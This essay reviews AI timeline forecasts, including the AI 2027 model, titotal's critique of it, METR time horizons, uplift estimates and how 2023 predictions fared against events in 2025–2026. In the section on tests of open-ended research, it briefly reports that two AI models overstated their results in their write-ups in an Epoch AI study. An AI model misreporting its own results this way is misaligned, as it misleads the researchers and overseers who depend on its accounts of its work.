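The full simulation gave a median of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's date is later than in the example mainly because he no longer expected saturation by the end of 2025. His median estimate for saturation was around the end of 2026. METR had reported no new record on RE-Bench in the first quarter of 2025, and a curve fitted to past scores also reached saturation in 2026.

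All three ranges were wide, and two extended beyond 2050. After allowing for factors outside the model, Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's 2028 and FutureSearch's 2033. None of them thought a superhuman coder was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027, as one does in *AI 2027*, but they thought 2027 was one of the most likely single years.

### Abilities that nobody can score

One LessWrong commenter argued that the method is biased towards early dates. AI companies work to raise their benchmark scores, so they improve fastest at whatever they can measure. The gaps are the things that are hard to measure, because any gap with measurable progress would be a benchmark that the companies were already working on. Forecasters should therefore expect the gaps to close more slowly than benchmark scores rise.

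The commenter, a professional programmer, expected to lose to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a coding contest, but the model could not do the commenter's job for even an hour without constant help. It treated messy situations like school exams and guessed when it should have asked. The commenter thought companies would not start working seriously on these weaknesses until about 2027 or 2028, once it was clear that higher benchmark scores weren't fixing them.

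Another commenter answered that the companies might be right to wait. If their researchers have more good ideas than time to try them, an AI that only speeds up coding is still very useful, and the companies can work on its judgement later, when they are moving faster.

Lifland and Jurkovic had some evidence about how large this gap is. METR rated its tasks by "messiness", meaning how much they resemble untidy real work. Jurkovic found that on tasks shorter than an hour, AI did as well on the messier ones in February 2025 as it had on the tidier ones about 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the lag was about seven months. A lag like this delays the superhuman coder by a year or so, not by decades. But METR could score even its messier tasks, so the lag for work that nobody can score is probably longer. Lifland had similar doubts, because progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised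 him but had smaller practical effects than he would have expected. I think the objection is a good reason to prefer FutureSearch's 18 months for poor feedback to Jurkovic's 3, but it doesn't establish whether 18 is enough.

### New ideas and computing power

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that RE-Bench tasks are straightforward engineering. If AGI needs new concepts as big as those that led to language models, AI might automate the easy part of research and leave the important part to people. Automating that part might also require a new concept, in which case faster engineering wouldn't help much.

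Kokotajlo thought this was a "mediocre addition" to the list of gaps. Experts had repeatedly said that language models could never do something without a new approach, and the models had done it a year or two later. He asked why the gap should take years to close even with algorithms improving five times as fast. Lifland expected experiments that use very few resources to lead to more new concepts. But he conceded that we would learn little from his method if AI needs such a breakthrough before it can speed up research substantially and benchmark trends can't predict when the breakthrough will come.

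Byrnes gave the example of belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities that Judea Pearl published in 1982. A computer from the 1960s could have run it, so he doubted that more computing power or more engineers would have produced it sooner. Radford Neal, who had worked on the method in the 1990s, replied that Robert Gallager had already published it in 1962, as a way to correct errors in transmitted data. Another commenter added that Gallager hadn't noticed how widely it applied, and that an AI able to read every paper could have pointed it out to anyone with a suitable problem.

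The correction weakens Byrnes's example, because the missing step consisted partly of connecting known ideas, which AI could plausibly do. But someone still had to find the method the first time, so the correction doesn't answer his general point, which he put forward only as a possibility.

Computing power is a more immediate limit. A commenter argued that researchers at AI companies can easily use all the computing power they are given, and that their experiments cost more than their salaries. Extra engineers, human or artificial, would then spend much of their time waiting for computing power. Another commenter guessed that companies used only about 4% of their computing power for experiments. Raising this to 67% would give them about 16 times as much for research, but they would have to stop training large models, including their next one.

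Lifland and Jurkovic did allow for this, guessing that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%. In May 2025 Lifland began to model labour and computing power separately, with diminishing returns to research effort. This change alone made the median date in the benchmarks-and-gaps model eight months later.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the forecast. The physicist had read the code and found that the simulation didn't use the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. It used ranges for the saturation date that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered themselves, and these differed a lot from the curve's result. The curve also depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2. With a ceiling of 1.4, scores would never reach the 1.5 that counted as saturation.

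titotal was more worried about how the forecasters extended the time-horizon trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and so on. An endless series of such doublings takes only 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2028. This happens whether AI starts with a horizon of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. titotal found little reason to choose this curve and showed that another one fitted the past data about as well while giving a horizon of only a few months in 2030.

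The assumption matters less in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which extends the trend over a shorter period. titotal thought that model was worse in other ways, because the forecasters had to guess what the time horizon, doubling time and research speed-up would be when AI saturated RE-Bench, instead of starting from the values METR had already measured.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. It was partly left over from a version they built before METR published its time-horizon data. They defended the ceiling because the reference solutions already scored 1 and they had reason to think much higher scores were possible. They also defended adjusting the numbers by judgement, since there wasn't enough data to forecast AGI without it, and said their model was still the least bad one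 available.

Lifland at first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median significantly, then edited the comment to say that it might. A longer reply later that year, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, gave updated results for the simpler model, which only extends the time-horizon trend. Corrections and improvements, most of them prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters still thought that time horizons would probably grow faster than exponentially, and said they should have given this more weight than 45%, because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches.

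A 30% chance is still high enough to take seriously, as Lifland and Kokotajlo argued. But a model whose median moves by more than two years when people check it is little help in choosing between 2027 and 2030. titotal was right that readers could easily mistake the forecast for an extrapolation from data. Lifland agreed that he should perhaps have warned them more clearly, though he said the work had also changed the forecasters' minds, with Kokotajlo moving his own median back to 2028 largely because of the model.

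## 2025 and 2026: the predictions compared with events

Erdil's two dates from the 2023 debate are the easiest predictions to check, and both were too late. He thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2028. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard in July 2025, 20 months after the debate, with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

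He also thought individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year by about 2033. In early 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked back at the debate in a comment under *AI Timelines*, noting that OpenAI had made $4 billion in 2024 and that AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling each year, which would bring OpenAI to about $36 billion in 2026. By April 2026, AI Futures Project put Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate extended over a full year) in the $10 billion range. Even if growth slows to between five and seven times a year, as AI Futures Project later assumed, a company would go from $10 billion to $30 billion in seven or eight months. Earning $30 billion within one calendar year would take a little longer, but 2033 still looks several years too late.

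Erdil found the point about revenue persuasive and cut his median for automating remote jobs from 40 years to 30, or about 2055. Progress in mathematics and revenue had exceeded his expectations by a factor of about two or three, but he made a smaller cut because he thought AI was still improving at the rate he expected in the abilities he had doubted most, such as staying coherent over long tasks and acting independently. This is consistent with what he said in 2023, but it means his two predictions with specific dates were poor tests of his view.

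Someone replied to Erdil by citing METR's time horizons. AI could succeed half the time on tasks of about 40 minutes, and that length had been doubling roughly every 200 days, so they thought AI might do a day's research or coding as well as a professional in perhaps four years. The trend then sped up. By April 2026 Kokotajlo put the doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half. At Kokotajlo's rate, 40 minutes becomes eight hours in a little over 14 months. But the person who replied to Erdil also pointed out that succeeding half the time on a self-contained task is much easier than doing a day's work as well as a professional.

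### The six stages

Kokotajlo's 2023 scenario was about a year faster than his median forecast, so the fact that events fell behind it does not by itself show that he was wrong. The size of the lag is still informative.

Greenblatt thought the scenario for 2024 was substantially, though not hugely, more bullish than what happened. In January 2025 Kokotajlo agreed that big new models were coming out more slowly than he had expected. Stage 2, a general assistant that people leave working in the background, was due in the third quarter of 2024. Cotra had expected a product by then that could book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it, but she still didn't have one in early 2025. However, her programmer friends were giving agents tasks that would have taken the programmers up to an hour.

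Stage 3 is too vague to judge. The model had to play "some video games decently on the first try", but Kokotajlo didn't specify how different those games should be from the ones it had trained on.

In stage 4, AI researchers get about twice as much done, which Kokotajlo predicted for the third quarter of 2025. This is the easiest part of the stage to check. A survey of heavy users at Anthropic that September found a median coding speed-up of 1.25 times. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an average of four times, and in August Kokotajlo estimated two times. Coding agents had also become popular by then, and Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion by early February. This part of stage 4 therefore arrived between spring and late summer 2026, 29 to 33 months after the debate instead of 21, or at about 65 to 70% of the scenario's pace. Outsiders can't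 easily check the other part, a model that keeps learning from its customers' tasks without levelling off.

Stage 5, in which AI does basically all the research at its developer, did not happen in early 2026. It still hadn't happened by late November, when Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Stage 6, superintelligence, did not arrive in the third quarter of 2026.

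In 2023, Kokotajlo said that after stage 4 he would give AGI by 2027 a 90% chance, and Erdil said 30%. In November 2026, both sounded less confident than that, which is reasonable because stage 4 came late and left less time. They still disagreed after stage 4, as their 2023 estimates had implied they would.

### RE-Bench and Cotra's second thoughts

Lifland gave a 50% chance that AI would saturate RE-Bench, defined as a score of 1.5, by the end of 2025, so he would not have been badly wrong either way. In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the model that depended on the benchmark with one that started from METR's time horizons. The quarterly updates of 2026 give no RE-Bench score, so they don't establish whether AI reached 1.5 in time. Kokotajlo predicted an AI that "crushes" RE-Bench by the end of 2025, but he never set a threshold.

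In early 2025, Cotra thought RE-Bench and similar benchmarks were on track to saturate within months. For RE-Bench this was too optimistic, at least by Lifland's standard, since the best score that spring was about 0.6.

She had expected these benchmarks to last about as long as MATH, a benchmark of competition problems released in January 2021. AI was halfway to saturating MATH after a year and a half and saturated it after about two and a half years. When agents seemed to be progressing almost twice as fast on these benchmarks, she shortened her timeline to close to Greenblatt's. He put his at the geometric mean of her 2023 median and Kokotajlo's, about seven years (√(13 × 4) ≈ 7.2).

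One reader thought Cotra was overstating what agents could do, and pointed to results on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested models on it, though not OpenAI's o3, and every model failed all ten attempts at almost all the tasks that took people more than 40 minutes. Another reader answered that the human times came from the fastest professional teams, so an ordinary specialist might need hours. The same scores can therefore mean a time horizon of under an hour or of several hours, depending on whose times are used.

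Cotra said her timeline would have matched Kokotajlo's if the personal assistants she expected had appeared on schedule and benchmark progress had still been twice as fast as she expected. She now deferred heavily to engineers at METR and at Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, who understood the same arguments and used the best systems every day.

### Replacing a programmer

Around the beginning of 2025, Kokotajlo, who doesn't code, proposed a test that he could run himself. He would describe machine-learning experiments or websites to AI agents and see whether they delivered them at least as quickly and as well as a competent professional would. The experiments would be the kind he wanted to run, which he thought were not very different from the work of engineers at AI companies.

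Kokotajlo was looking for something to bet on with Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer who doubted that language models would lead to AGI. Ruthenis suspected that a model solves problems by retrieving the best-fitting template from its training, while a person works out a new approach as they go. If so, a model would go wrong on any task that was longer or more unusual than its templates could handle.

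Kokotajlo suggested a harder version in which an AI reads his notes on a safety research agenda, carries it out, and reports back, with one 20-minute chat a day. Ruthenis thought even this might not be convincing, because the task has a fixed length and developers could train templates into the AI to cover it. He wanted to see an AI solve harder and harder research problems as it thinks for longer, with hardly any more human attention. Success in mathematics wouldn't count by itself, because a model can propose proofs and check them until one works, and most research has no such checker.

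AI has probably passed the easy half of Kokotajlo's test. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which he published with Lifland and Brendan Halstead in August 2026, included a "vibe-coded" forecasting calculator, meaning one that an AI wrote from plain-language instructions. But he had specifically said that simple websites were not enough. The part of the test about experiments depends heavily on his own judgement, because he decides what he wants to run and whether a competent professional would have done it better. The test is useful to him for noticing a change, but this subjectivity makes it poorly suited to settling a bet.

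### How much faster AI makes AI research

The best evidence that AI is automating AI research comes from speed-ups, often called "uplift". An uplift of 2 means that engineers get coding done twice as fast with AI as without it. Estimates for 2026 differ a lot:

| Source | Uplift | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study | 1.04 to 1.2 | Developers' work with and without AI |
| Greenblatt's private estimate | 1.7 | All labour on AI research and development |
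| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | Coding at AI companies |
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 | Staff members' own estimates |

METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part in a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic's figures are probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and these people also build the tool. Even so, Kokotajlo's figure matches what Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast for research engineering by early 2027, so progress looks at least as fast as it forecast.

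The share of code that AI writes is less informative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger counts as a miss. But even if AI did 90% of all coding work instantly, the remaining 10% would still take people as long as before, so the uplift would be at most tenfold. In practice it would be lower, because people also have to check what the AI wrote.

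Kokotajlo and his colleagues extrapolate the uplift to estimate the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

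Starting from METR's 1.2 instead gives May 2029, and starting from the staff survey's 4 gives September 2027. So a large disagreement about how useful AI is today changes the date by only 20 months. The doubling time matters more. If it were ten months, Kokotajlo's other numbers would give early 2030.

He based the five months partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling every two months. He and his colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because the model in the second survey was unusually good for its date. He then lengthened it again, to five, out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two surveys weren't quite alike, since the first covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code. If the staff exaggerate by the same amount each time, the growth rate is still roughly right,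 but they may exaggerate more as they get more excited.

### Tests of open-ended research

AI models have been less impressive in outside tests of whole research projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

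In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions on which the original researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

These studies address different items in Lifland's list of gaps. METR's time horizons measure task length, where progress has been fastest. The uplift figures come closest to covering the whole list, because real engineers work in large codebases, on several connected projects, and often without a clear goal. METR's low uplift figure suggests that some of those gaps were still large, at least outside the AI companies. The work by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that agents can now handle the engineering of a small project. The agents struggled with the poor-feedback gap, since they could not learn from any automatic score that an expert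 would reject the result.

Epoch's task did have a score, but the models mostly lacked a good enough idea, a problem Byrnes had warned about in 2024. A failure like this doesn't count directly against an early Automated Coder, which only has to code, but it does count against the assumption that fully automated research will follow soon after. As evidence on the other side, Halstead cited early results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on tasks whose answers can be checked.

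In January 2025, Kokotajlo predicted that AI agents would produce buggy, mostly unimportant research. The agents of mid-2026 fit that description fairly well, about half a year later than he had expected. By his timetable, reliable research would follow around the end of 2027.

### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project also compared events with its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found in April 2026 that progress was going about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. By August its estimate was 70 to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Part of the increase may come from changes in method, because the forecasters had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the comparison and had begun to estimate public and internal speed-ups separately.

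They thought the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind, close to the six in the scenario. But the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, which it does in mid-2026 in *AI 2027*. Their largest numerical error was about public attention, which hardly rose in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They also now think they set the scenario's starting point too high, because AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had assumed.

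Publishing the misses is useful, but they are still grading their own predictions. Other reviews give a mixed picture of forecasters in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasters who expected more from AI in 2025 than they got. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found mostly underestimates in the 18 months to October 2026. Only AI company leaders were generally too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. By that standard, Kokotajlo's scenario has done well, since events have moved at 65 to 90% of the pace it predicted.

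### What moved Kokotajlo's median

His median moved later for most of 2025 and then came back:

| When | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
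| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029, inferred |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 2027, at slightly better than even odds |

In February 2025 Kokotajlo credited the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, but AI Futures Project also quotes him as suspecting that it convinced him because he had just watched the gains from training ever larger models slow down. That August, after a conversation with Greenblatt, he gave the end of 2029 as his estimate. By November he thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*.

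Kokotajlo's timelines began to shorten again in early 2026. METR's time horizons kept growing fast with new models, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, and now thought one-year tasks would be enough. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone shortens his timeline by about six months, roughly a third of the total shift.

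In August the forecasters added uplift and revenue as alternatives to time horizons. For revenue, they estimated how fast the leading company's revenue rises as its models improve and guessed what it would be when the Automated Coder arrived. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they all rely on the same projection of how fast AI improves. He and his colleagues admitted that they might have favoured their existing views without noticing.

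Lifland, working from the same model, had a median of January 2030. The two differed far more on the date by which an Automated Coder was 90% likely, which Kokotajlo put at April 2030 and Lifland at October 2070. Lifland added time for undiscovered mistakes, as he had with the *AI 2027* model, and he thought his earlier caution had proved right.

A METR report that autumn led many people to reconsider their timelines, and AI Futures Project published another update in November, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

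### Erdil in November 2026

Kokotajlo and Erdil met again in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median for full automation. That is 23 years earlier than the median he gave in 2023 for remote jobs, and only four years later than Cotra's median at that time. Kokotajlo's date is back near where it started, but he now expects automated AI research in 2027, whereas his original date was for AI able to do nearly all remote jobs.

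Erdil and Kokotajlo now disagree mostly about the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data, each improvement helps them find the next, and perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. The time horizons and uplift figures show how much AI helps while companies are still adding chips and people are still choosing the experiments, so they don't measure this scenario directly.

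Erdil also expected that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop. Whether this should shorten his timeline further depends on how the AI learns. He had said in 2023 that he would change his mind if an AI could pick up an unfamiliar kind of game in an hour. Beating a game after long training on thousands of similar ones would not meet that condition.
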